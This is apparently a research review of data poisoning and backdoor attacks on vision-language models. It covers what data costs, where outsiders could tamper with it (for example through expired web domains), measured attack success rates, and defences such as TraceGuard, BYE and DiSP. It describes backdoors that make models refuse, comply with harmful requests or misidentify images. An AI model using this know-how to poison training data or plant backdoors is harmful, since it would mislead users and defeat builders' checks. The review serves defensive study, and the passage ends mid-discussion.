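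Long model-written responses can add substantially to the cost of human-recorded data. For *OpenCUA* (2025), people recorded 22,000 computer tasks over six months for about $20,000, or $0.91 each. A model then wrote reasoning for each recording, at an average cost of $0.60. Deitke and colleagues kept such costs down by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the programs that draw charts and a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, to write questions about the charts.

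Rejected examples also cost money. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) edited images to make a model's wrong answers correct, for instance by enlarging a small red block that the model had called large. Each generated image cost 0.35 yuan and each human check cost 0.0568 yuan. Only 30.48% of the candidates that reached the editing stage were accepted, so each accepted example cost at least 1.15 yuan in image generation alone. The checkers handled 500 items an hour, or about one every seven seconds.

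Computing costs are easier to measure. One training run in Wiedmann and colleagues' FineVision study took about 20 hours on 32 H100 processors, or 640 processor-hours. At an illustrative $3 per processor-hour, that is $1,920. They trained on each of four collections before and after removing test images, so those eight runs would cost about $15,000. Their filtering experiments required additional runs.

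Training on a selected subset of the data can reduce computation, but the selection takes computation too. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *COIDO*, point out that many methods score the data by running the model over the entire dataset, which takes about as much computation as the fine-tuning they are meant to shorten. Their method trains a small scoring model on a random 20% of the data, then selects 20% for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on that selection kept 98.2% of the full-data performance.

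### An estimate for 100,000 examples

The wage, token prices and checking price in this estimate come from sources published in 2026. The other figures are assumptions.

- **Written by people:** One person takes five minutes to write a question and answer about an image, and another takes one minute to check them. This is ten examples an hour, the same pace as in *OpenCUA*. Both people earn €18.30 an hour, and a euro is worth $1.15.
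- **Written by a model:** The teacher model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 for each example, at the Qwen prices above. The builder discards half of the examples, so the teacher has to write 200,000. People check all of them at 0.0568 yuan each, and a dollar is worth 7 yuan.

Both versions leave out the cost of images, software, management and training annotators.

| Cost | Written by people | Written by a model |
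|---|---|---|
| Writing | $175,000 | $70 |
| Checking | $35,000 | $1,600 |
| Total | $210,000 | About $1,700 |

The human version costs more than 100 times as much. Even at two minutes per example in total, it would cost $70,000. If the teacher model were 100 times as expensive, its writing would still cost only $7,000.

The gap shrinks when the examples are harder to write or check. At *OpenCUA*'s price of $0.60 each, 200,000 responses with long reasoning would cost $120,000. If the checkers spent a minute on each example and earned €18.30 an hour, checking would cost $70,000. The low total therefore depends on short answers and very quick checks.

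### The argument that cost creates risk

The risk is data poisoning, which means placing examples in a training set in order to change the trained model's behaviour. The full argument has five premises:

1. Good instruction data is expensive.
2. Builders therefore take data from contractors, public collections or teacher models.
3. Outsiders can place examples in those sources.
4. A small number of examples is enough to change the model.
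5. The builders' checks miss them.

*VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) states the first links. It says that collecting instruction data is labour-intensive, so people use outsourced datasets or services such as GPT-4, which exposes their models to attack. *ProjLens* (2026) makes a similar case about companies that offer VLMs, saying that they often rely on web crawling or outside labelling. Both papers state these links briefly before moving on to the attacks. Evidence about prices and sources is enough to assess the first three premises, but testing the last two requires poisoning experiments.

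The first premise holds for data that people write or check carefully. It is much weaker for short model-written answers, which almost any team can now afford.

Cost is only part of the reason builders use other people's data. Deitke and colleagues paid for a large collection of their own and still fine-tuned Molmo on 16 public datasets, because those datasets teach specific skills. Even a builder with plenty of money may want other people's data for its variety.

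Outsiders can be involved in preparing data even at a large company. For a research project at Alibaba, Cui and colleagues started with a public set of questions, used a Google model to plan and check the image edits and an OpenAI model to make them, then had 12 people from outside annotation companies review the results. The project doesn't show how Alibaba prepares data for its commercial models. Large companies can also curate their data in-house, but they disclose too little for the public to know how many do.

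If prices have fallen so far that $70 buys 200,000 short examples, a small team can make private data instead of downloading a stranger's. This removes some opportunities for attack, since nobody can upload a file to a dataset that exists only on the builder's computers. However, the builder then depends on the teacher model. Anyone who corrupted a popular teacher could affect every dataset made with it, although this is probably much harder than adding examples to a public collection. Builders can reduce the risk by running a downloaded teacher themselves, so that its provider can't change it without their knowledge, but they would still need to get images from somewhere.

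### Where outsiders could alter the data

The third premise covers several points of entry, and an attacker would have different powers at each.

| Point of entry | Who could alter the data | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped images | Whoever controls the web address | Images, but usually not the text |
| Annotators | A worker or the company that employs them | Questions, answers or approvals |
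| Dataset hubs | The uploader or someone who takes over the account | Whole examples |
| Shared drives and project websites | The owner or someone who gains access | Whole examples |
| Conversion scripts | The person or model that writes the script | Every example the script handles |
| Teacher outputs | The provider or someone who corrupts the teacher | Responses, and often instructions |

Wiedmann and colleagues gathered FineVision's data from hubs such as Hugging Face, institutional and personal cloud storage, code repositories and project websites. Some of it came from well-known research datasets, and some, including 552,340 images of formulas and 3,013 invoices and receipts, came from individual account holders. At least 12 of the 185 subsets had already passed through another merged collection, MathV360K. When an individual uploads data, there may be no institution to notice a stolen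 account or a replaced file, though that doesn't make the upload suspicious in itself.

Tampered data could also have entered through the conversion scripts that Claude helped write. People reviewed these scripts and their output, mainly to confirm that the output matched the source. This guards against a faulty script but not against a corrupted source, since a script that works correctly would copy a planted example too.

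### The price of altering web images

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how outsiders can tamper with a dataset after its release. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Later users then download images that the dataset's makers never saw.

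The researchers studied ten datasets of this kind and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each for no more than about $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that together cost less than $1,000. The researchers bought a few domains from each dataset, served no images and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

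"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also describes an attack on datasets built from Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before a snapshot would stay in that copy permanently.

To test whether controlling only the images was enough for an attack, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-style model on it. The attack made the model misclassify the chosen image in 60% of trials.

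This result applies less directly to instruction data. The attacker in the study controlled images but not captions, so they could not write a response for a VLM to imitate. If a teacher wrote the response after the attacker switched the image, it would probably describe the new image. Storing copies of images also limits the attack. About 1.5 million of FineVision's images come from subsets built on LAION data, but FineVision distributes saved copies, so buying a domain now would not change them.

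Dataset makers can prevent such switches by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets adopted the researchers' recommended checks, although three large ones released later in 2023 did not include hashes. Strict checks can also reject harmless images. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images (45%) had changed since its release and would have been rejected, even though none of the few thousand domains that the researchers sampled appeared malicious.

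Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. In CC3M, an older caption dataset, they found one domain whose new owner was serving advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M. The search covered only caption datasets and downloads up to August 2022, so it provides little evidence about instruction data or more recent years.

Later research doesn't fill this gap. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) analyses 11 studies of attacks during training, but it covers peer-reviewed research rather than incidents. The attacks in *VL-Trojan* and *ProjLens* were experiments on open models. None of this work is evidence that anyone has poisoned the instruction data of a VLM in public use, though it doesn't rule that out.

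### What different attacks require

Some poisoning changes how a model responds to ordinary inputs. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, which takes effect only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, so the model can seem normal in tests. In clean-label poisoning, each image appears to a human reader to match its text. An attack can be both a backdoor and clean-label.

*VL-Trojan* assumes an attacker who can change the image, instruction and response in a few examples but cannot control training. The attacker also knows the model's vision encoder but not its other parts, which is reasonable for many open VLMs because their encoders can be downloaded. The assumption that the attacker can rewrite responses is more restrictive. A dishonest annotator or dataset uploader could do this, but the owner of a web domain usually could not.

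*ProjLens* assumes an attacker with access only to the fine-tuning data. Its experiments used one altered example for every ten clean ones, though the paper describes the number of altered examples as minimal. One contributor would rarely supply that share of a collection as large as FineVision, but a contractor could easily supply it for a company's small custom dataset.

Clean-label attacks also require a way to add examples, but they are designed to pass human review. Jain and colleagues describe one called Shadowcast, which uses poisoned images that look the same as ordinary ones. A worker or uploader could therefore attempt it even if a person reviewed every example.

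An attacker using a typical backdoor needs access first to the training data and later to an input where the trigger can appear. Some designs avoid the second requirement. Jain and colleagues cite a backdoor that activates when the model discusses a particular object or concept, so an unsuspecting user could trigger it with an ordinary question. They also cite an attack on the vision encoder, which many VLMs may share. This attack requires no access to the instruction data, so a clean dataset would not prevent it.

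## What poisoning experiments have shown

The argument that costly data makes VLMs easier to attack holds only if a small number of planted examples can change a model. Researchers test this by poisoning their own training sets, tuning a model on them and measuring the attack success rate. This is the share of test inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted, and it depends on how much clean data was mixed with the planted examples, what counts as success and how often an unpoisoned model would have given the same answer.

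### Planted examples that look accurate

Many poisoning experiments involve backdoors, which affect only inputs that contain a trigger. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead tried to change a model's answers about ordinary photographs, so that people using it normally would get false information.

The poisoning was clean-label, meaning that each planted text matched what a person would see in its picture. One example might pair a photograph of a nutritious meal with a text that describes it as healthy. But the researchers had altered the picture, too faintly for people to notice, in ways that changed the vectors the encoder produced. A model trained on enough of these examples began to describe real junk food as healthy.

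The study covered four tasks:

| Ordinary photograph | False answer the attacker wanted |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | This is Joe Biden |
| A check-engine light | The car is low on fuel |
| Junk food | The food is healthy and nutritious |
| Children playing video games | The activity is good for physical health |

Xu and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 ordinary image descriptions plus between 5 and 200 planted examples, then tested it on 200 new photographs per task. In the Trump and engine-light tasks, 30 planted examples raised the success rate above 60%. With 50, the model mistook Trump for Biden more than 95% of the time and misread the engine light more than 80% of the time. Because the clean set was small, those 50 examples equaled about 1.4% of its size.

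The poisoned models did about as well on two general benchmarks as a model trained on clean data, so a builder who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect anything.

The food and video-game tasks were harder to score because a model can call food healthy in many ways, so GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each answer conveyed the attacker's message. Xu and colleagues report that 50 planted examples were effective here too, but the video-game result has to be compared with the rate for a clean model. LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already described gaming as good for physical health for about half of the test images, so a 50% success rate on this task would mean the poisoning had no effect.

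Human evaluators also checked 270 answers per task and agreed with GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts 99% of the time. They found that the poisoned models' answers remained coherent and mostly relevant to the image, with a slight drop in relevance for junk food. The researchers describe such answers as persuasive, but they did not measure whether readers came to believe that the food was healthy.

The attack is strongest when the attacker has a copy of the model's vision encoder. Xu and colleagues tested it without one by preparing the planted examples on two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and training LLaVA-1.5 on them. Success rates were lower, but they still rose with the number of planted examples, except on the junk-food task with examples prepared on MiniGPT-v2.

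*CBV* (2026) reports a clean-label backdoor that outperformed earlier ones on four VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL, and was about as effective as attacks whose text visibly contradicts the image.

### A backdoor from 116 examples

In *VL-Trojan*, Liang and colleagues planted a backdoor in OpenFlamingo, an early open VLM. The poisoned model was supposed to caption ordinary images normally but caption an image as a banana whenever a trigger was present. They altered 116 examples, or 0.5% of a captioning dataset, which implies that the dataset had about 23,000 examples.

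When the attacker had access to the vision encoder, the backdoor worked on 99.82% of test images from COCO. The quality of ordinary captions barely changed. The clean model scored 87.17 and the poisoned one 87.19 on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those written by people. With only 23 planted examples, 0.1% of the dataset, the backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time.

Five older image attacks did much worse on the same test, with success rates between 0.8% and 37.3%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the frozen encoder. An encoder trained along with the rest of the model can learn to represent the trigger as an important feature, but a frozen one produces almost the same vectors for a photograph with a small mark on it as for the photograph without it. The model is then trained to give two different answers to nearly the same input, and it struggles to learn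 the false one.

*VL-Trojan* overcame this by using a trigger designed for the particular encoder. Image triggers designed for three other encoders succeeded 0.7%, 1.1% and 64.6% of the time. Adding a trigger to the text of the question as well raised the success rate to at least 97.7% in all three cases. Freezing the encoder therefore offers some protection against image triggers if the attacker doesn't know which encoder the builder uses, but little against triggers in the text.

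### Comparing goals and models

Attacks are hard to compare across papers because each team chooses its own model, data and definition of success. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark, applies 12 attacks to the same two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, in versions with about 7 billion parameters. Its main experiments mixed about 200 planted examples with 20,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of roughly 1%.

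The attacks had five possible goals:

- **Refusal:** the model declines an ordinary request.
- **Added text:** the model answers normally, then adds a sentence the attacker chose.
- **Harmful compliance:** the model carries out a harmful request it should refuse.
- **Wrong object:** the model calls one thing another, such as a car a banana.
- **Wrong picture:** the model answers as if it had seen a different image, in this case the *Mona Lisa*.

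The table gives the range of success rates for attacks with a text trigger and attacks with an image trigger. The last column gives the poisoned models' scores on VQAv2, a dataset of ordinary questions about images. Before any tuning, LLaVA-1.5 scored 76.7 and Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.1.

| Goal | Model | Text trigger | Image trigger | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 0–99.9% | 75.1–75.3 |
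| Refusal | Qwen2.5-VL | 99.9–100% | 5.2–94.9% | 81.7–81.8 |
| Added text | LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 0–93.5% | 75.2–75.3 |
| Added text | Qwen2.5-VL | 99.6–100% | 0–29.9% | 81.6–81.8 |
| Harmful compliance | LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7–99.9% | 31.0–99.7% | 75.2–75.3 |
| Harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-VL | 99.7–100% | 34.6–100% | 81.6–81.7 |
| Wrong object | LLaVA-1.5 | 53.1–73.0% | 17.1–70.2% | 75.2 |
| Wrong object | Qwen2.5-VL | 18.2–77.5% | 19.9–36.3% | 81.5–81.7 |
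| Wrong picture | LLaVA-1.5 | 98.1–99.7% | 0.6–98.9% | 75.1–75.3 |
| Wrong picture | Qwen2.5-VL | 97.6–99.6% | 3.0–79.1% | 81.6–81.9 |

Text triggers worked almost every time for four of the five goals, while image triggers ranged from useless to nearly perfect. When an attack used both, the models mostly learned the text trigger. In three such attacks with the refusal goal, the text trigger alone set off the backdoor at least 99.8% of the time, and the image trigger alone never did.

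Some of the lower success rates overstate the effect of the attacks. The weakest image trigger for harmful compliance in LLaVA-1.5 has a success rate of 31.0%, but the same model complied with 28.2% of harmful requests that had no trigger, so the backdoor accounts for at most about three percentage points.

Making the model name the wrong object was the least reliable goal for text triggers. It is also the closest of the five goals to what Xu and colleagues attempted, since it changes a detail inside an otherwise normal answer. Refusal and added text both involve a fixed sentence, which is easier to learn and score. High success rates for fixed sentences may therefore be a poor guide to how easily an attacker could introduce subtler errors.

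The scores on ordinary questions barely differ between attacks, which suggests that poisoning had little effect on them. They are 1.2 to 1.6 points below the original models' scores, but the table can't show whether poisoning caused any of that drop, because it compares the poisoned models with models that had no further tuning. A model tuned on only the 20,000 clean examples would have been a better baseline. The tuning clearly changed the models' style. Qwen2.5-VL's captioning score rose from 37.6 to about 138, probably because it had learned to write short captions like COCO's.

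Weak image triggers became much more effective with more planted examples. One trigger never made LLaVA-1.5 refuse with 200 planted examples, but did so 99.3% of the time with 1,000, a poisoning rate of about 5%. The same trigger made the model describe the wrong picture 59.5% of the time when the researchers froze the encoder and 98.4% when they trained the whole model. This difference fits the explanation in *VL-Trojan*. But a lighter fine-tuning method that also left the encoder frozen reached 93.6%, so freezing the encoder does not reliably prevent the attack.

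The clean-label attack from *Shadowcast* scored 0.0% on both models. The benchmark tested whether it could make them mistake cars for bananas, whereas Xu and colleagues designed it for similar subjects, such as two politicians or two dashboard lights. This result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that the attack has a narrower range than its name might imply to ordinary users.

### Whether the count or the share matters

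Whether 100 planted examples still work in a collection of millions depends on whether the attack needs a certain share of the training data or a certain number of examples. A larger dataset makes the first kind of attack harder, but it offers much less protection against the second and gives the attacker more places to hide the examples.

The estimated number of planted examples needed in a larger collection depends heavily on whether their share or their count matters. The table shows how many each experiment would need if the share had to stay the same. If only the count mattered, the number in the second column would be enough for a collection of any size.

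| Experiment | Planted examples | Share of clean set or dataset | Same share of LLaVA-1.5's data (665,000) | Same share of FineVision (24.3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 50 | 1.4% | 9,500 | 347,000 |
| Liang and colleagues, *VL-Trojan* | 116 | 0.5% | 3,300 | 122,000 |
| *BackdoorVLM* | 200 | 1% | 6,700 | 243,000 |

The best evidence comes from text-only models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They generally trained larger models on proportionally more text. In the training data, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger.

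At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller, yet the backdoor worked about equally well.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is more relevant to instruction data. They tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of planted examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate. They got similar results when they tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

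In small datasets, even ten poisoned examples can affect a model's behavior. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for text models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, planted ten examples that made up 1% of the training set. The attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and the success rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models in at least one version of the attack. The effect rarely spread beyond the type of task the attacker had chosen.

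Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of Souly and colleagues' experiment for VLMs. Most VLM studies add planted examples to a clean set of fixed size, so the number and share of planted examples rise together and their effects can't be separated. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three image attacks on LLaVA stopped working entirely when the planted share fell to 0.1%, but the number of planted examples also fell.

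*VL-Trojan* comes closer to testing whether an attack's success depends only on the share of poisoned examples. Liang and colleagues also planted 116 examples in a dataset about three times as large, where they made up 0.16% of the total. Their own attack still worked 99.98% of the time. The success rate of one older attack fell from 37.3% to 26.8%, while that of another rose from 30.7% to 37.2%. If only the share mattered, all the attacks should have become weaker. However, the larger dataset taught a different task, spotting differences between two pictures, which could have affected the results.

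A later study by an overlapping team suggests the same thing. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) assembled 350,000 instruction examples and poisoned 0.2% of them, or about 700. Success rates reached 97%. The attacks tested included the same two older ones, which had succeeded at most about 37% of the time on COCO images with 116 poisoned examples. Poisoning a smaller share but a larger number of examples worked better, although the training data differed here too.

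The absolute number of poisoned examples may matter more for backdoors than for attacks like Shadowcast. A rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, so adding more clean examples does not teach the model to ignore it. However, a large collection probably contains thousands of pictures of junk food with accurate answers, and each one works against Shadowcast's planted examples. The 3,500 descriptions that Xu and colleagues used may have included very few of junk food. Their 50 poisoned examples could therefore have much less effect in a large collection, even if 50 examples of a backdoor would still work there.

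### How far the results reach

The VLMs in these studies are small by current standards. Most have 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, whereas the language model that Lee and colleagues connected to an encoder in 2026 has 743 billion. It isn't clear whether larger models are easier or harder to poison. Attack success rates in *VL-Trojan* mostly rose with model size, while *PoisonForge* found no consistent relationship.

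The training sets have stayed small too. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), published in November, includes tests on Qwen3-VL, but its main experiments use 6,000 images, 300 of them poisoned. Other studies poison shares of the data that would be hard to achieve in practice. *Test-Time Attention Purification*, following earlier work, poisons half of the training data in its main experiments. Such settings are useful for studying how a backdoor operates inside a model, but they provide little evidence of what an outsider could do to a large public collection.

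Attacks can also fail when the images people use differ from those in the poisoned dataset. The domain-shift study restyled training images in an Expressionist or Realist style, poisoned 5% of the examples and tested OpenFlamingo on ordinary photographs. The table shows three of the attacks.

| Older image attack | Success after expressionist training images | Success after realist training images |
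|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| LowFrequency | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Blended | 99.2% | 98.4% |

When training and test images had similar styles, every image attack succeeded more than 76% of the time at a poisoning rate of 10%. A change of style can therefore nearly disable one backdoor and leave another intact. Even the protection against BadNets was weak, because the attack still worked well when 90% of the training images were restyled. Rewording the answers in the training data generally made the attacks more successful, for reasons the researchers only partly explain.

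Most of these experiments test a model immediately after the poisoned stage, but a model such as Qwen3-VL goes through distillation and reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, which might weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further pre-training on clean text slowly reduced the attack's success rate, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. They did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports mixed results from earlier studies of text models. In some, backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while in others sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning weakened them.

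Attackers can also poison the data used in later training stages. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned 2% of the preference data for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which made the model mistake red traffic lights for green ones in 98% of tests. A Shadowcast-style attack succeeded in only 2.2% of those tests, so a method that works during instruction tuning may fail at the preference stage.

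Like the work discussed earlier, these studies don't document any attack on a VLM in public use. Attacks during training are also a fairly small part of the research on multimodal models. They account for 11 of the 65 works whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, and most of the others concern attacks on finished models. Souly and colleagues note that there has been less research on whether attackers could poison fine-tuning data through contractors than on whether they could plant text on the public web.

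A researcher can also make sure that every planted example reaches the model. An outside attacker would have to add examples to a source that a builder later chooses, and the builder might train on only part of it. If the builder kept a random 15% of a collection, as in the selection experiments by Safaei and colleagues, seven or eight of 50 planted examples would remain on average. The attacker would need to plant about 330 to have 50 left.

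## Whether poisoned examples can be found or undone

A quality filter can catch poisoned examples only if they look like bad data, and clean-label examples are made to look good. Such a filter would otherwise be the easiest defence, because builders already filter instruction data for quality.

### Quality filters as a defence

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, measured how well existing filters find planted examples in 19 attack set-ups, nine of which involve fine-tuning a VLM. The filters included CLIP-Score, the image-text match score also used in data selection, and VDC, which uses pretrained vision-language models to look for contradictions between image and text, much as a judge model would. In the table, the first figure is the share of planted examples a filter removed, and the second is the share of clean examples it removed. TraceGuard is the researchers' own method.

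| Attack | CLIP-Score | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan | 96.6% / 4.6% | 86.2% / 16.2% | 100% / 9.6% |
| TrojVLM | 6.6% / 3.5% | 18.4% / 20.1% | 100% / 0% |
| CBV | 7.6% / 4.9% | 8.0% / 10.6% | 90.0% / 5.8% |
| Shadowcast | 0% / 5.2% | 14.0% / 23.4% | 100% / 7.4% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% / 4.6% | 46.9% / 23.0% | 98.4% / 5.4% |

Both ordinary filters did well on VL-Trojan, probably because its planted captions contradict the picture. They did badly on Shadowcast and CBV, which are clean-label attacks whose text fits the picture, and on TrojVLM, which inserts a fixed phrase into an otherwise accurate response. On these three, VDC removed a smaller share of the planted examples than of the clean ones, so poisoned examples made up a larger share of the filtered dataset than of the original.

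The comparison doesn't cover perplexity, visual necessity or duplicate removal. What these filters would catch is a matter of inference.

Many experiments use a fixed target phrase such as "You have been hacked lol", to which a clean model assigns low probability. A filter that discards hard-to-predict responses could remove it, but a method that selects the hardest examples would tend to keep it. Neither method is likely to single out Shadowcast's descriptions, because they are fluent.

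Visual necessity depends on which model calculates it. A clean model assigns the target phrase about the same low probability with and without the image, so the score is near zero and the filter would discard the example. A model already trained on the planted examples could give the same example a high score. If the trigger raises the probability of a one-token target from 0.001 to 0.9, the score is ln(0.9 / 0.001), or about 6.8, and the filter would choose this example before almost any other. Selection methods that train their scoring model on part of the same pool run this risk.

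Visual necessity might detect Shadowcast's poisoned examples better than CLIP-Score does. In a scoring model with the same encoder, the vectors for the altered meal photograph would resemble those for junk food, so the text about healthy food should be harder to predict than with an unaltered photograph. With a different encoder, the example might look normal.

Removing duplicates could catch copied images or a response repeated word for word. But planted examples can use different images, and harmless responses such as "Yes" are repeated far more often than any planted phrase.

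Discarding data at random does little, because it leaves the share of planted examples roughly unchanged. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, dropped a random fifth of a training set in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. The attack's success rate against LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA went from 97.3% to 97.1%.

### Before training: patterns across examples

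A small group of planted examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, and TraceGuard relies on this. Each example can look normal, but the group usually has something in common, such as a phrase or an odd pairing of subjects, so Li and colleagues compare examples with each other. They use frozen image and text encoders, so they don't need to train the VLM first.

One of their six measurements takes the ten images most similar to an example's image and checks whether the texts are similar too:

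neighbour support = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

Here s₁ is the cosine similarity between the example's text and the first neighbour's text, and so on for the other neighbours. A picture of a dog described as a boat would score low, because the texts for similar pictures mention dogs. A second measurement compares the images of examples with similar texts. Two more detect other mismatches between image neighbours and text neighbours. The last two measure how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether deleting it makes the text fit its neighbours better.

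No single measurement works for every attack, so TraceGuard combines them into five rankings and counts how many place an example in their top 10%. To decide how many examples to suspect, it compares groups of different sizes from the top of one ranking:

value = share of the dataset × (average count inside the group − average count outside − 2)

In a made-up example, one group contains 5% of the data and has a gap of 3.5 between the averages, so its value is 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075. Another contains 20% of the data and has a gap of 2.2, so its value is 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04. TraceGuard would start with the smaller group because its value is higher. It then adjusts the group by looking for uncommon phrases that its members share, or for a sharp drop in one of the measurements. Against one attack, this adjustment raised the share of planted examples found from 5% to 100%, while the share of clean examples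 removed fell from 20.1% to 4.4%.

After training on the filtered data, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups. But ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on CLIP-style training, still succeeded 94.0% of the time after TraceGuard removed 91% of its planted examples.

The results at different poisoning rates are more worrying for large datasets. TraceGuard missed the planted examples at all four rates below 5%, and an outsider adding examples to a large public dataset would usually poison much less than 5% of it.

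TraceGuard also removed examples from datasets that contained no poison, taking 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a dataset that mixed sources. Most instruction collections mix sources. Removing a random part of such a collection often does little harm, but TraceGuard tends to remove unusual examples, which may be the only ones that teach a rare skill.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know how TraceGuard works. Evading it sometimes made the attack much weaker. In one case, the share of planted examples found fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any filtering also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%. But TraceGuard found only 12.7% of another attack's planted examples, and that attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

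### During fine-tuning: using the backdoor to find its source

Rong and colleagues call their method Believe Your Eyes (BYE). The builder first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, which lets any backdoor form, then runs the model on every training example. BYE records the model's attention as it starts its answer, meaning the weights that set how much each image vector contributes. In a backdoored model, attention tends to concentrate on the trigger. Entropy measures this concentration:

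entropy = −(a₁ ln a₁ + a₂ ln a₂ + … + aₙ ln aₙ)

Here a₁ is the share of attention on the first image vector, a₂ the share on the second, and so on. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image vectors, so even attention gives an entropy of ln 576, or about 6.4. If one vector received 90% of the attention and the others split the rest equally, the entropy would be about 1.0.

BYE uses the layers in which the entropies of the training examples fall into two distinct groups. It averages each example's entropy over those layers, discards the examples in the lower group and fine-tunes the model again on the rest. It needs no clean data, but the builder has to train twice.

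The main tests used a black square as the trigger, a fixed phrase as the target and training sets of 6,218 to 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. BYE found 80–99.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 92% of what it discarded was poisoned. In LLaVA-1.5, the attack's success rate fell from 83–99.9% to at most 1.4%. In InternVL2.5, it fell to 7–12%.

BYE was tested against an informed attacker, but that attacker only spread several patches across the image. BYE found 89% of the planted examples, and about a fifth of what it discarded was clean, but the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Shadowcast uses no trigger, so the signal BYE relies on may be missing.

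BYE also assumes that a model writes its answer one token after another. Diffusion-based VLMs instead start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several rounds. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiSP, a method for these models that rewrites suspect responses rather than discarding the examples.

DiSP also starts by training on the suspect data. For each example, it then masks the image vectors that most affect the model's first prediction, 30% of them in one model and 50% in the other. With the trigger hidden, the compromised model usually gives an ordinary answer. DiSP replaces every response in the dataset with these answers and fine-tunes the compromised model on the result.

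On two diffusion-based models, DiSP reduced attack success rates from at least 90% to at most 1.5%, with almost no loss on MMMU. Masking vectors at random left the rate at 88% or more. The training sets had only 500 or 1,000 examples, of which 20% or 40% were poisoned. Wan and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows the method.

### Whether clean retraining removes a backdoor

Gou and colleagues found that retraining on clean data largely repairs a model that has learned from random errors. Those errors affect answers to ordinary inputs, so clean examples contradict them directly. A backdoored model already answers ordinary inputs well, and clean examples never contain the trigger, so retraining on them does little to change how the model responds when it appears.

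Wan and colleagues tested this by removing every planted example, which a real builder could not do, and retraining on the remaining clean examples. They seem to have continued training the compromised model, since a new model would have had no backdoor to remove.

| Backdoor | Model | Before | After clean retraining | After DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | LLaDA-V | 98.5% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
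| Adds a marker to the response | LLaDA-V | 92.5% | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| Calls a dog a boat | LLaDA-V | 94.5% | 78.5% | 0.5% |
| Refuses the request | LaViDa | 93.5% | 59.5% | 1.5% |
| Adds a marker to the response | LaViDa | 93.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Calls a dog a boat | LaViDa | 90.0% | 26.0% | 1.0% |

DiSP probably did better because its dataset still contains the triggered images, now with ordinary answers. These examples teach the model to ignore the trigger.

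In a larger test on standard VLMs, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, planted six kinds of backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, using a captioning task and a question-answering task. They then fine-tuned each of the 24 compromised models for two epochs (full passes) on clean data.

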